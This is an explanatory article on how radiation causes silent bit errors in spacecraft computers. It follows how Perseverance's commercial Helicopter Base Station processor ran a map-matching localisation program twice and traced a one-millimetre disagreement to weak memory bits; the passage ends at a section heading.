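# Silent data corruption in space computers and how repeated computation detects it

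## How radiation causes silent errors in a computer

In January 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover calculated its position on Mars twice from the same pictures, and the two results differed by one millimetre. Nash, Verma and colleagues describe in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* how this difference led engineers to find about 25 damaged bits in the memory of the computer that did the calculation. That computer uses a commercial phone processor.

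Silent data corruption is a wrong result that a computer delivers without any error signal. The program finishes normally, and neither the log nor the result looks unusual. Manufacturing defects and ageing can cause it, and so can radiation, because one fast particle can deposit enough charge in a chip to change a bit. This change, called an upset or bit flip, does the chip no lasting harm, and the next write to that bit replaces the wrong value. But anything the program computes from the bit before then may be wrong.

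*Tutorial* (Pellish, 2017), a NASA course on radiation in electronics, traces the idea that radiation can cause upsets to a 1962 paper by Wallmark and Marcus, and the first reported cases to satellites in 1975. In 1978, upsets were also found on the ground, caused by alpha particles from traces of uranium and thorium in the chips' packaging. The first report of cosmic rays upsetting memories on Earth came in 1979.

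### Where the particles come from

*Mars Attacks! Software Protection Against Space Radiation* (Wang, Myint and colleagues, 2023) lists three sources of ionising radiation in space. Galactic cosmic rays are atomic nuclei, mostly protons, that arrive from outside the solar system at close to the speed of light. The Sun constantly gives off charged particles in the solar wind and occasionally releases much more energetic ones in storms. Earth's magnetic field traps protons and electrons in the Van Allen belts.

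The amount of radiation that reaches a chip depends on where the chip is. The atmosphere and the magnetic field absorb or deflect most of it before it reaches the ground, but cosmic rays also break up in the air into showers of secondary particles. *Radiation Risks and Mitigation in Electronic Systems* (Todd and Uznanski, 2016) identifies the neutrons in those showers as a primary source of radiation at ground level. Satellites in low orbit have less air above them and are also exposed to trapped protons.

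Mars has no global magnetic field and therefore no radiation belts. In *Mission Assurance Approaches and Results*, Allen, Adell and colleagues (2020) used a model of the Martian surface for Ingenuity, the small helicopter that Perseverance carried. In this model, the thin atmosphere stops nearly all solar particles. The planet blocks half the sky, which halves the cosmic rays, and the atmosphere, equivalent to two or three inches of aluminium, halves them again, so a computer on the surface faces about a quarter of the cosmic-ray flux of open space. Shielding a rover's computer with that much aluminium would add a lot of weight and still let half the cosmic rays through, which suggests why engineers cannot solve the problem with shielding alone.

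### How one particle flips a bit

A charged particle that crosses silicon knocks electrons loose along its path, leaving a track of free electrons and "holes", the vacancies the electrons came from, which behave like positive charges. The electric field across a transistor's junctions pulls the two kinds of charge apart. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) describes how the dense track of a heavy ion creates a temporary funnel at the junction, and how the remaining charge evens out by diffusion after the funnel dissipates. The circuit receives a short pulse of current, to which Todd and Uznanski attribute almost every single-particle effect.

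The ionizing effect of a particle is usually measured by its linear energy transfer (LET), the energy it deposits per unit of path length divided by the density of the material. Silicon yields one electron-hole pair for about every 3.6 electronvolts deposited, so a particle with an LET of 10 MeV·cm²/mg frees roughly 100 femtocoulombs of charge in each micrometre it crosses. A cell of dynamic memory stores a few tens of femtocoulombs, so a single heavy ion that strikes the right place can corrupt the stored bit.

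Protons are far more common and far weaker, with LETs well below 1. Pellish explains that they cause most of their upsets indirectly, when a proton hits a nucleus in the chip and produces fragments that ionise the material. These fragments have much higher LETs and short ranges. Slow protons can also cause upsets directly. Neutrons have no charge, so they can cause upsets only indirectly.

What the pulse does depends on the circuit it lands in.

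- **Static memory**, which chips use for caches and registers, holds a bit in a loop of two inverters, each driving the other. If the pulse pulls one side of the loop to the wrong voltage for long enough, the other side follows, and the loop then holds the wrong value as firmly as it held the right one.
- **Dynamic memory**, the main memory of nearly every computer, holds a bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. Here the particle only has to add or drain enough charge to carry the cell across the threshold between 0 and 1.
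- **Logic** stores nothing, so the pulse travels along a wire as a brief false signal and usually dies out. It becomes an error if it reaches a storage element just as the clock tells that element to take in a new value.

One particle can also upset several neighbouring cells at once. *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) points out that these multiple-cell upsets can defeat error-correcting codes. They are also hard to count, because a conventional beam test reads the memory only after a period of irradiation, when two separate hits on adjacent cells look the same as one hit that upset both. If the flipped bit is in a control register instead of in data, the whole chip may reset, change its operating mode or stop responding, which engineers call a functional interrupt.

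### Latch-up and total dose

Latch-up is a different kind of event and is more dangerous to the hardware. Ordinary chips place two types of transistor side by side, and the layers between them form an unintended switch called a parasitic thyristor. A particle can turn this switch on, which connects the power supply to ground for as long as power flows. *Shields Up! Software Radiation Protection for Commodity Hardware in Space*, by Wang, Myint and colleagues, cites flight experiments in which heat damaged a latched-up processor after around five minutes. Cutting the power clears the fault, but a reboot alone may not.

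Latch-up is hard to detect in time on modern chips. Older chips drew about an extra ampere when they latched, but Wang and colleagues cite a measured increase of only 0.07 A on a recent manufacturing process, while the normal draw of a commercial processor can vary between 1.7 and 4.5 A. Running a calculation twice does not protect against latch-up, so spacecraft need a separate safeguard, typically a current monitor that can switch the power off.

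Total dose affects a chip slowly, over months and years, as some of the holes that radiation creates get trapped in the insulating oxide layers and their positive charge builds up. Todd and Uznanski describe how one type of transistor switches on at lower and lower voltages while the other needs higher and higher ones, timing margins shrink, leakage currents grow, and transistors eventually get stuck permanently on or off.

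Particles also knock silicon atoms out of their places in the crystal. Todd and Uznanski treat this displacement damage as a cumulative effect too and say the technology behind most digital chips generally does not suffer from it. That may hold for logic, but it applies poorly to dynamic memory, where losing a minute amount of charge from one cell is enough to lose a bit.

### Weak and stuck bits

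A dynamic memory cell consists of a capacitor and a transistor that connects it to the rest of the circuit. Every cell loses charge, because the transistor never switches off completely and charge also leaks through the surrounding material. A cell's retention time is how long it can hold its value. This is roughly the charge it can lose before the value becomes unreadable, divided by the leakage current, so ten times the leakage gives a tenth of the retention time.

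To preserve the data, the memory reads each row and writes it back before the charge is lost. The standard interval between refreshes is 64 milliseconds. *Electron-Induced Upsets and Stuck Bits in SDRAMs in the Jovian Environment* (Söderström, Matana Luza and colleagues, 2021) reports tests on chips that, at this interval, received 128,000 refresh commands a second, enough to cover all 8,192 rows in 64 milliseconds.

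According to *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022), only a small set of worst-case memory cells needs refreshing at the standard rate. In tests of undamaged memory modules described in *Understanding Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern DRAM Chips* (2017), no cell failed until the refresh interval reached 512 milliseconds, even at a lowered supply voltage. At 2,048 milliseconds, an average of 66 cells out of billions failed at 20 °C, and 2,510 failed at 70 °C. Heat speeds up the leakage, so retention time falls exponentially as temperature rises, according to *Experimental Characterization, Optimization, and Recovery of Data Retention Errors* (2018).

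Radiation reduces this margin. A healthy cell might hold its charge for two seconds. If damage raises its leakage about 31-fold, its retention time drops to 64 milliseconds, and it may then lose its value between refreshes. The next refresh reads the drained cell and writes the wrong value back. A cell that fails like this some of the time is called a weak bit, and one that always reads the same value is called a stuck bit. These errors go in one direction, towards the drained state, which represents 0 or 1 depending on how the manufacturer laid out the chip.

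*Technology Dependence of Stuck Bits and Single Event Upsets* (Söderström, Matana Luza and colleagues, 2023) recounts that early studies attributed the damage to "micro-dose", a concentrated dose from one particle within a single cell. Studies of newer memories point to displacement damage, especially crystal defects between the transistor and the capacitor that let charge leak. A single particle can cause this leakage, or it can result from many small defects adding up.

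The 2021 experiment with electrons showed both routes. In one 512-million-bit memory under a beam of 123 MeV electrons, errors first increased in proportion to the number of electrons, producing ten single flips and thirteen stuck bits. Then, at about 50 kilorads, the count rose sharply. Söderström and colleagues attribute the first phase to single electrons, each creating a large cluster of defects, and the second to small clusters accumulating. A sample under photons, which ionise silicon but displace few atoms, had no errors until its own count rose suddenly. This is consistent with displacement causing the first phase, though only one sample was tested under photons.

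They also argue that the single flips and the stuck bits came from the same kind of damage, differing only in severity. If so, some apparent one-off flips in dynamic memory come from cells with slight permanent damage, which blurs the distinction between upsets that leave a cell unharmed and lasting weak bits.

Weak bits are hard to identify. Many of the damaged cells worked normally for long periods and failed only occasionally, either because their retention time was close to the refresh interval or because it changed spontaneously. In the 2023 proton tests by Söderström and colleagues, the worst-hit cells partly recovered over time, while the cells with the least initial damage got worse. A list of bad cells can therefore become outdated without any new radiation. Weak bits are a more serious problem than upsets for repeated computation, because a weak bit is still present during the second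 run, whereas an upset is very unlikely to strike the same bit twice.

### What becomes of a flipped bit

A bit that flips in main memory while a program is processing an image often has no effect. The program may never read that location again, or it may overwrite the error with a new value first.

If the program does read the flipped bit, the effect depends largely on what the bit stands for. A pixel with brightness 100 is 01100100 in binary. Flipping the last bit changes the brightness to 101, which would affect hardly any image-processing step. Flipping the first bit changes it to 228, which makes a bright speck in a dark patch. Even the speck may not matter if the program only has to find which of a thousand map positions fits the picture best, and the best fit stays the same. Engineers call it masking when a fault disappears before reaching the output.

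Flips in other bits do affect the program. When a flip changes a memory address, the program tries to access memory that does not belong to it, and the operating system terminates it. When a flip changes a loop counter, the loop may run almost indefinitely. Crashes and hangs waste time, but the operators notice them. An error is silent when the changed value is plausible enough for the program to continue but important enough to alter the answer.

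Wang and colleagues flipped random bits in 20 runs of an unprotected image-processing program. Eight runs showed no effect, nine ended in a visible error, and three returned a wrong result with no sign of an error. Twenty runs are far too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, and the proportions would differ for other programs.

### Error-correcting memory

Hardware can also correct a flipped bit. Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with every word that let the hardware repair one wrong bit and detect two. The standard method is a Hamming code with an added parity bit.

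Number the positions 1 to 8. Data go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Position 1 holds a check bit that makes the number of 1s in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 even. Position 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and position 4 for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. Position 8 makes the number of 1s in the entire word even. For the data 1011 the memory stores the word in the first row:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
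|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bit 6 flipped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bits 3 and 6 flipped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bits 3, 5 and 6 flipped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If bit 6 is wrong, the checks at positions 2 and 4 fail and the check at position 1 passes. The positions of the failed checks add up to 6, the address of the bad bit, so the hardware flips that bit back. If bits 3 and 6 are both wrong, checks 1 and 4 fail, which would point to bit 5, even though bit 5 is correct. But the whole word still has an even number of 1s, and a single flip would have made that number odd, so the hardware reports an error it cannot repair.

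Three flips can cause silent data corruption even when the memory's error correction is working. In the last row, the first three checks pass and only the overall count is odd. The hardware therefore flips bit 8, as if it were the only wrong bit, and returns 0101 instead of 1011.

Real memories commonly use the same scheme with eight check bits for every 64 data bits. Three flips in one word are rare if each requires a separate particle. Designers therefore spread the bits of a word across the chip, so that one particle crossing several neighbouring cells flips one bit in each of several words. Scrubbing, which means regularly reading through the memory and correcting any errors found, keeps flips from accumulating in a word. A stuck bit weakens these protections. Hodson, Pellish and colleagues (2021) point out in *Avionics Radiation Hardness Assurance (RHA) Guidelines* that it permanently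 uses up the word's one correction, so the next upset in that word can be detected but not corrected, and two or more further upsets may go undetected.

The protection also applies only to data in memory. In the processor, data pass through caches, registers and arithmetic circuits. If one of these produces a wrong value that is then written to memory, the memory computes check bits that match it.

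Sources differ on how well caches are protected. Wang and colleagues write that commodity processors lack error correction in both their caches and their computing pipelines. Guertin (2019), in *Radiation Effects on ARM Devices*, a review of tests at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, states that processors have had error correction on their larger, second-level caches for over 20 years, and that the small first-level caches have mostly had parity, a single check bit that reveals an error without locating it. Guertin has the better evidence, having counted corrected errors in the second-level cache of a later Snapdragon phone chip. Neither source claims that the pipelines of ordinary processors have such protection. Guertin also warns that phone processors come with very little documentation and that error correction is often a setting that can be turned off.

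### A hardened and a commercial processor

Perseverance carries both kinds of computer. Its main one uses the RAD750, a hardened processor, which means one that its makers designed and tested to withstand radiation. The other sits in the Helicopter Base Station, a unit inside the rover that NASA installed to talk to Ingenuity, and uses Qualcomm's Snapdragon 801, a chip for phones and drones. Nash and colleagues compare the two:

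| | RAD750 | Snapdragon 801 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 133 MHz | four cores at 2.36 GHz |
| Working memory | 128 MiB, error-correcting | 1.55 GiB, no error correction |
| Storage | 2 GB, error-correcting, validated | 32 GB, error-correcting, not validated |
| Operating system | VxWorks 6.7 | Linux 3.8 |
| Hardened | yes | no |

A single Snapdragon core runs through almost 18 clock cycles in the time the RAD750 takes for one, and the Snapdragon has four cores and twelve times the memory. Clock rates are a crude measure of speed, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. The gap exists because radiation-proof chips are difficult and expensive to develop and certify, and the market for them is tiny. Todd and Uznanski estimate that a hardened programmable logic chip costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a commercial one. The faster Snapdragon's drawback is that a flipped bit in its main memory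 stays flipped until a program overwrites it, and simulations predict far more uncorrected flips there than in the RAD750.

Labels do not always make this difference clear. At CERN, a "radiation-hardened" system shows no adverse effects up to stated limits, while a "radiation-tolerant" one is susceptible but keeps working because its designers have dealt with the consequences. Pellish uses "radiation-tolerant" for parts whose designers considered radiation from the start. "Space-qualified" is looser still and can mean only that a mission tested and accepted a part. Hodson and colleagues warn that suppliers' quality-screening grades do not indicate how much radiation a part can withstand.

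Ingenuity, which also flew with Snapdragon 801s, is a good example of accepting radiation risk without hardening. Allen and colleagues screened 30 of its roughly 200 commercial parts for latch-up and similar destructive failures. Four of the 16 parts tested at an LET of 10 failed, as did seven of the 14 held to the stricter limit of 37. The team replaced the failed parts where it could. Two parts that latched up without breaking had no substitute, so the engineers limited the current to them. Qualcomm (2021) says it measured how parts degraded after exposure to radiation, which allowed the laboratory to model the risk. Allen and colleagues describe their approach as the usual methods with "more willingness to accept risk".

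The helicopter's engineers aimed for a 99.99 per cent chance of avoiding destructive failures over ten hours of powered operation on Mars, and left flipped bits for a later stage of analysis. The Snapdragon in the base station landed with the rover in February 2021 and was still calculating positions five years later. The helicopter's screening did not harden that processor against radiation or give its memory a way to correct flipped bits.

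## The Mars rover's position calculation and the checks around it

Mars has no satellite navigation, so Perseverance estimates how far it has driven by comparing camera pictures taken every few feet, a method called visual odometry. Each comparison is slightly off and the errors add up. On a long drive, the rover's estimated position can be wrong by up to 35 metres, according to NASA.

The rover keeps a running estimate of its position error. Verma, Nash and colleagues explain in *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* that this uncertainty grows by 5 per cent of the distance driven, or by 50 per cent over any stretch where visual odometry fails. On one drive of 655.8 metres over three Martian days, or sols, it rose from zero to 32.92 metres. The 5 per cent rate is deliberately cautious. Visual odometry could in principle do better, but small errors in the rover's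 heading can cause large errors in position.

Human planners mark dangerous ground on an orbital map as "keep out" zones, and the rover widens every zone by the current uncertainty in its position. This keeps the rover safe but can close off a safe route. On sol 385, two sols into a drive, the uncertainty had reached almost 27 metres and the widened zones left no way through, so the rover stopped after 14 metres. Specialists on Earth then worked out its position, which reset the uncertainty to zero, and the rover drove 245 metres the next sol.

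Mapping specialists have located Mars rovers since 2004 by matching a panorama from the end of a drive to the orbital map. This can take a day or more, because the pictures have to reach Earth and the answer has to go back. The delay mattered little when rovers drove tens of metres per sol, but Perseverance has driven as much as 412 metres in one, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), a release from JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover. At 5 per cent of the distance driven, a drive of that length adds about 21 metres of uncertainty.

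### Why the work went to the Helicopter Base Station

The rover's main computer, a RAD750, could not easily do the matching. The program needs about half a gigabyte of working memory, several times what that computer has, and Verma and colleagues estimate that it would take at least ten times as long to run on it. Perseverance has a second RAD750 with a programmable chip for image processing, but stereo vision and visual odometry already take up that chip's capacity.

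The Helicopter Base Station was idle whenever Ingenuity was not flying, and NASA says it is more than 100 times as fast as the main computers. It was also a safer place to try new software, because a crash there does not stop the main computer, which can discard a suspect result. Updates to the base station are easier because they need only the team's approval and a file upload, while the main computer's software changes about once a year, after a long formal review.

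Engineers designed the base station to store and route Ingenuity's messages, and the drawback of using it is that its cable to the main computer carries only 10 kilobytes a second. Sending the pictures takes about half an hour, while the calculation takes a minute or two. The rover can do other work during the transfer and doesn't need the answer immediately, so there is plenty of time to run the calculation twice.

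### How the program finds the rover on the map

*Censible* (Nash, Dwight and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm, which slides an overhead picture of the rover's surroundings across an orbital map until the two match. The map comes from HiRISE, a camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, and each pixel covers 25 centimetres of ground. A separate map gives the height of the terrain at one-metre spacing.

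Before the search starts, the rover finds its heading from the position of the Sun. This sets the orientation of the overhead picture, so the program only has to find how far to move the picture north or south and how far east or west.

The rover takes a full panorama, usually five pairs of pictures from its left and right navigation cameras. The program evens out the brightness, because the lenses darken the edges of each picture and exposure times differ. It then finds the same points in each left and right picture. A nearby rock shifts more between the two than a distant one, so the program can calculate the distance from the shift.

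From these distances the program builds an overhead mosaic with the same 25-centimetre cells as the map. It keeps only points between 3 and 40 metres away, which leaves out most of the rover's body and the distant ground where stereo distance estimates are poor. When several points fall into one cell, it averages them. The mosaic still has holes behind rocks and where the rover blocked the view. The mosaic in JPL's *Mars Global Localization Pinpoints Perseverance’s Location* shows one such gap.

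The program uses a census transform, which records only whether each pixel is brighter than each of its neighbours. Comparing brightness directly would work badly because the rover and the orbiter have different cameras and photograph the ground under different light. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 and its eight neighbours have 90, 120, 130, 95, 80, 100, 70 and 110. Writing 0 where the central pixel is brighter and 1 where it is not gives 01100101. If the map shows the same patch at half the brightness, the eight bits stay the same.

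The program counts how many of these bits differ from the bits for the corresponding map pixel, a number called the Hamming distance. If the map pixel has 01100111, the distance is 1. The program ignores comparisons that involve a hole in the mosaic. It adds up the distances over the whole mosaic to get a score for one possible position, and a lower score means a better match.

A typical search covers 30 metres in each direction, or 240 by 240 possible positions. For each position, the program also compares the shape of the ground. It subtracts the average height from the mosaic and from the patch of map beneath it, then sums the squared differences between the two. This score has less weight in the total than the first.

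The position with the lowest total is accurate only to the nearest cell. To refine it, the program fits a curved surface to the totals for that cell and its eight neighbors, then takes the surface's lowest point. If the surface fits badly, the program instead fits one parabola along the row and another along the column. Finally, it corrects for the way a flat map stretches east-west distances.

### How accurate it is

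Nash and colleagues tested the algorithm on all 264 panoramas available from the rover's first two and a half years, which covered every Martian season. An independent team of mapping experts had already located each one by hand. The algorithm's positions differed from theirs by 0.36 metres on average. In 99 per cent of cases the difference was under 0.93 metres, and the largest was 1.07 metres.

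The experts' own positions are good to about half a metre, so some of that 0.36 metres may be their error. Verma and colleagues also say that the panoramas allowed them to develop the algorithm quickly, so this was not a test on terrain the developers had never seen. Even so, the gap between this method and the alternatives is very large:

| Method | Average error | Errors over 5 m |
|---|---|---|
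| Census transform with heights | 0.36 m | 0 of 264 |
| Normalised cross-correlation | 24.97 m | 225 of 264 |
| Mutual information | 24.33 m | 216 of 264 |
| Heights without the census transform | 14.17 m | 185 of 264 |

The two alternatives in the middle rows are standard ways of comparing images, and both depend on the brightness values themselves. The mission's error limit was 5 metres.

Two of the team's other experiments help show what a flipped bit might do. Shrinking the camera pictures from 1280 by 960 pixels to 320 by 240, which discards 15 of every 16 pixels, did not increase the average error. Leaving out the curve fit raised it only from 0.36 to 0.37 metres. The algorithm can therefore lose a lot of detail without harm, and the curve fit, which produces the last few millimetres of the answer, adds almost nothing to its real accuracy.

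### Why a flipped pixel moves the answer by about a millimetre

One changed pixel in the mosaic can affect at most 16 brightness comparisons, eight with that pixel at the centre and eight with one of its neighbours at the centre. Each comparison adds 0 or 1 to a position's score, so the change can raise or lower any position's score by at most 16.

The following example uses invented scores. The best cell has a score of S₀ = 900, its neighbour on one side has S₋ = 1000, and its neighbour on the other side has S₊ = 1010. The lowest point of the parabola through these three scores lies at this distance from the centre of the best cell, measured in cells:

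(S₋ − S₊) / (2(S₋ − 2S₀ + S₊))

Here that is −10/420, or −0.0238 of a cell. A cell is 250 millimetres wide, so the answer lies 5.95 millimetres from the centre, on the side of the neighbour with the lower score. Now suppose a flipped bit changes one pixel:

| | S₋ | S₀ | S₊ | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flip | 1000 | 900 | 1010 | −5.95 mm |
| Flip raises S₋ by 2 | 1002 | 900 | 1010 | −4.72 mm |
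| Flip raises all three by 2 | 1002 | 902 | 1012 | −5.95 mm |

The answer moves by 1.23 millimetres in the second row and does not move in the third, because there the parabola shifts upwards without changing shape. The flip also cannot change which cell is best. At worst, the best cell's score rises by 16 and a neighbour's falls by 16, which narrows the 100-point gap between them by only 32 points.

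Real scores are far larger than the 900 in the example, because a mosaic that reached 40 metres in every direction without holes would have about 80,000 cells and 640,000 comparisons. One changed cell should therefore matter less. But a flip in a camera picture happens before the stereo matching, where it could shift several points and change several cells. The example shows how a shift of about a millimetre can happen, but it cannot predict the size of any particular shift.

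The height score has no such limit, because the program squares the differences. The map file stores heights in 16 bits, in steps of one centimetre, so a flip in the highest bit changes a height by about 328 metres. A flip like this after the program had loaded the map could distort the total score enough to make the program select a different cell. Most flips in this program should be harmless or nearly so, but a few could cause an error of many metres.

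### How many flips to expect

The developers' estimates of how often radiation flips a bit in the Snapdragon vary widely. Verma and colleagues give a simulated rate of 4,313 a day in one part of their paper and "around 10" in another. In *Shields Up!*, Wang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the rover software, give 1.6 a day. The highest figure is for near-worst conditions in geostationary orbit, where the radiation is harsher than on the Martian surface. That may explain part of the gap, but neither paper reconciles the numbers.

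The difference between 4,313 and 10 bit flips a day matters for the design. On a copy of the rover's hardware on Earth, the calculation took 81 seconds with five pairs of full-size pictures. About four flips would occur during every run at the higher rate, while fewer than one run in 100 would have any at the lower rate.

Wang and colleagues also report that a tool for detecting silent corruption ran for two hours on Mars without finding an upset. At the highest rate, about 360 flips would be expected in that time, so that rate is almost certainly too high for the rover, provided that the tool checked a reasonable share of the memory. The two lower rates are both consistent with the result, since even at 10 flips a day there is a 43 per cent chance of seeing none in two hours.

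### The original checks

The team designed its checks around upsets. Verma and colleagues describe a sequence of checks that starts with the files, continues through two complete runs of the calculation and ends on the main computer.

The base station stores the program, its settings and the orbital map, and receives the pictures and driving data before each calculation. It recomputes every file's checksums with two standard methods, MD5 and CRC32, and compares them with the ones supplied. A mismatch means something changed in storage or in transit.

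The files also carry Reed–Solomon codes, extra bytes from which the computer can rebuild damaged ones. With 2t extra bytes in a block, it can repair any t wrong bytes. The storage chip has its own error correction, but the manufacturer keeps the design secret, so the team could not judge how good it was. Repairing a file also avoids sending it again over the slow cable. If the repair fails, the base station rejects the file.

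A file check cannot detect a bit flip in the copy of a picture that the program is using in the Snapdragon's main memory, because the stored file and its checksum remain intact. Running the calculation twice is meant to catch these flips, along with any in the processor.

In the first run, the program has three minutes to calculate a position. Without this limit, the rover could wait indefinitely for an answer if a bit flip made the program or the whole base station hang.

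The base station then restarts, which takes about a minute and a half. This clears the memory and loads fresh copies of the operating system and shared libraries from storage. Otherwise, a flipped bit in either could survive into the second run and corrupt both results in the same way, which is called a common-cause fault. The restart cannot repair a weak or stuck memory bit.

In the second run, the program reads the files again and repeats the whole calculation with the same time limit. If an upset altered one of the results, the two should differ.

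Doing the two runs one after the other is slower than doing them at once on two of the Snapdragon's four cores, but it avoids a risk from the cache the cores share. Wang and colleagues explain that if a bit flips in that cache, both cores may read the same wrong value and produce the same wrong answer. The extra time matters little here.

Each run wrote its result to a file, and the original rule was to reject the result if the two files' checksums differed, according to a 2026 paper by Nash and colleagues. A checksum shows that two files differ but not by how much, so a disagreement of one millimetre was treated the same as one of ten metres. This made sense for isolated upsets, because they should be rare and the rover could try again, but it works less well if small differences appear in run after run.

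**Confidence thresholds.** If the algorithm itself picks the wrong place, perhaps because the ground is featureless, two runs on the same pictures will still agree. The checks therefore include minimum values for two measures of confidence. *Censible* describes one, the curvature of the surface fitted around the best score. A deep, narrow dip means the best position is clearly better than its neighbours, while a shallow one means several positions match almost equally well. In the example above, the curvature along one line is S₋ − 2S₀ + S₊, or 210. If both neighbours had scored 905, it would be only 10.

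The main computer rejects a result that would move the rover's estimated position too far. Visual odometry may be tens of metres off after a long drive, but a correction of several hundred metres cannot be right. This limit helps catch a high-confidence match in the wrong place, or a bit flip that changes one of the leading digits of the answer.

**Final acceptance.** The base station returns its result with a checksum so that the main computer can detect damage in transit. It also returns the starting position it used and the checksums of the program, settings and map. The main computer uses these to check that the calculation had the right files and starting position. It then compares the results of the two runs and changes the rover's position only if every check passes.

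Leaving this decision to the hardened processor protects against an error that repeated runs can miss. Wang and colleagues point out that a bit flip in the final comparison could turn "different" into "the same". A failed check does little damage because the rover keeps its old position estimate, with its larger uncertainty, and people on Earth can still locate it as before. In their 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues make the same point about navigation in general, saying that detecting an error is enough because the computer can simply repeat the calculation.

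If the two results match, that is good evidence that no isolated upset changed the answer. Verma and colleagues go too far in writing that a match means no upsets have occurred "with near certainty", because a masked bit flip leaves the results identical. They also claim that the chance of a wrong position due to radiation is near zero. That claim rests on a model of the errors, and the test on 264 panoramas cannot confirm it because nobody flipped any bits during the test.

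The chain contains no check for latch-up. Verma and colleagues considered the risk minimal because the base station is never on for long.

### The sandbox and the 2023 trials

The team also had to keep the new program from damaging the base station, which Ingenuity still needed in 2023. They ran it in a sandbox, a restricted environment built from tools already in the base station's Linux system. One tool hides all files outside a chosen directory, and others limit the program's memory and processor time and which cores it can use. More elaborate sandboxes existed, but the team would have had to upload them to Mars.

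On Earth, the engineers tested the sandbox with deliberately harmful programs. Some leaked memory or accessed memory that did not belong to them, some kept starting new threads, and others tried to erase the file system. Verma and colleagues report that the sandbox could contain such errors. However, it does not ensure that the result is accurate, because a program can return a wrong position without breaking any of the sandbox's limits. The sandbox first ran successfully on Mars on 21 July 2023.

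The team tested the localisation program for over 100 hours on a full replica of the rover at JPL. The replica has nearly the same hardware and runs the same software, but it cannot reproduce the radiation on Mars or the thin air, which carries heat away slowly. To test the program under those conditions, the team had to run it on the rover itself. The program was small enough to send easily, at 744 kilobytes plus 250 kilobytes for a map of an area 200 metres square.

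On 15 September 2023 the base station ran the program on pictures the rover had taken earlier. The run took 32 seconds and the temperature reached only 45 °C. The rover sent the calculated position to Earth without using it.

Verma and colleagues say the trial confirmed that heavy computing would not overheat the base station and that radiation errors are infrequent. The temperature reading supports the claim about heat for a run of that length, but one short run is far too little evidence that errors are infrequent. At 10 flips a day, the chance of any flip in a 32-second run is about 1 in 270, so a run without errors was to be expected. Even at 4,313 a day, there would have been only one or two flips, and the program might have masked them.

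Neither trial tested the whole sequence, in which the rover takes new pictures, sends them to the base station and decides whether to accept the answer. A full test required new software on the main computer. Verma and colleagues planned the first one for early 2024, with the rover again ignoring the result. Updating and testing the matching software on Earth took nine months, and the first attempt was in December 2024.

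## The one-millimetre disagreement on Mars, its cause and its remedy

The first complete test on Mars came 15 months after the short trial of September 2023. The rover's main computer received its new software on 15 May 2024, and the team planned the test for 23 June. Then a problem in a checking tool on Earth delayed the test by more than three months, according to *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025).

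The engineers also found a bug in one of their own safeguards. The command that checks files passing between the main computer and the base station always changed the checksum stored in those files. Nobody noticed until later testing because the replica rover had not been available during early development. The team wrote a patch and got it approved in a few days. On 2 December 2024, the team loaded the rover with orbital maps of Lookout Hill, its next destination.

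### A failed transfer and a small difference

On 16 December the rover ran the sequence in "shadow mode", in which it calculates a new position but does not use it. The program and its other files reached the base station intact, but the first camera picture arrived with the wrong checksum, and the test failed.

The team's leading explanation was an upset. Nash and colleagues say the engineers reviewed the base station's error records and then sent the same files through the replica on Earth, where every transfer worked. The old checksum bug was an unlikely cause because it had affected every file, while this error affected only one.

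The replica test showed that a software fault triggered by those files was unlikely. But it could not rule out damaged memory on Mars, because the replica on Earth has its own memory chips.

A rough calculation also counts against an upset as the cause. At 10 kilobytes a second, the cable carries about 18 megabytes in half an hour, or around 1 per cent of the Snapdragon's memory. At 10 flips a day, the chance of a flip hitting any of those data during the transfer is less than 1 in 400. At the higher simulated rate of 4,313 a day, about one flip would be expected to hit them. An upset was therefore a plausible explanation only if the higher rate was roughly right. The earlier two-hour search on Mars, which found no upsets, suggests that rate was far too high.

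The team repeated part of the test, which was an easy way to check. On 24 January 2025 every file arrived intact, and the engineers took this as support for the upset explanation. An upset would not be expected to happen again, but the support was weak because a memory cell that fails only now and then would also leave most transfers intact.

The base station then ran the calculation twice. Both runs located the rover very accurately, but the two positions differed by one millimetre. The original rule required the two result files to have identical checksums, so the check rejected them.

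Nash and colleagues were pleased that the comparison had worked as intended in flight. They suspected another bit flip, this time in one of the images used for stereo matching. A changed pixel can easily move the result by about a millimetre, which was consistent with the difference they saw. But this was the team's second error in two tests, and they had attributed each to a separate chance event.

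### From bad luck to damaged memory

The engineers reran the test to check that the stereo problem would not happen twice in a row, but found what Nash and colleagues call "minor random data corruption across six runs on Mars". Weak or stuck bits became the leading explanation.

At an estimated 10 flips a day and 81 seconds per run, the chance of a flip in at least two of six runs is about 1 in 800, and some of those flips would not change the answer. Only the highest estimated rate, about four flips per run, could have produced errors this often.

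Weak bits explain the pattern more easily. The program can use up to half a gigabyte of memory, and the team later found between 15 and 27 weak bits in a gigabyte. If the bits are spread evenly, a run that uses the full half gigabyte would have between 7 and 14 of them in its working memory. A weak bit that decays to 0 does no harm when it should hold a 0, so perhaps half of these would matter at any moment.

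Permanent damage can give different answers in two runs on the same pictures, probably because of the way Linux allocates memory. A program uses virtual addresses, and the operating system maps each block of them, called a page, to any free physical page. A weak bit might therefore end up in a camera picture during one run, in the height map during the next and in unused space during a third. Weak bits also fail only some of the time.

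Running the calculation twice exposed the damage because it affected the two runs differently. If the same weak bit had corrupted the same pixel both times, the results would have matched and the rover would have accepted a slightly wrong answer. Restarting the base station between runs does not rule this out, because Linux may choose the same memory pages again.

### The memory test

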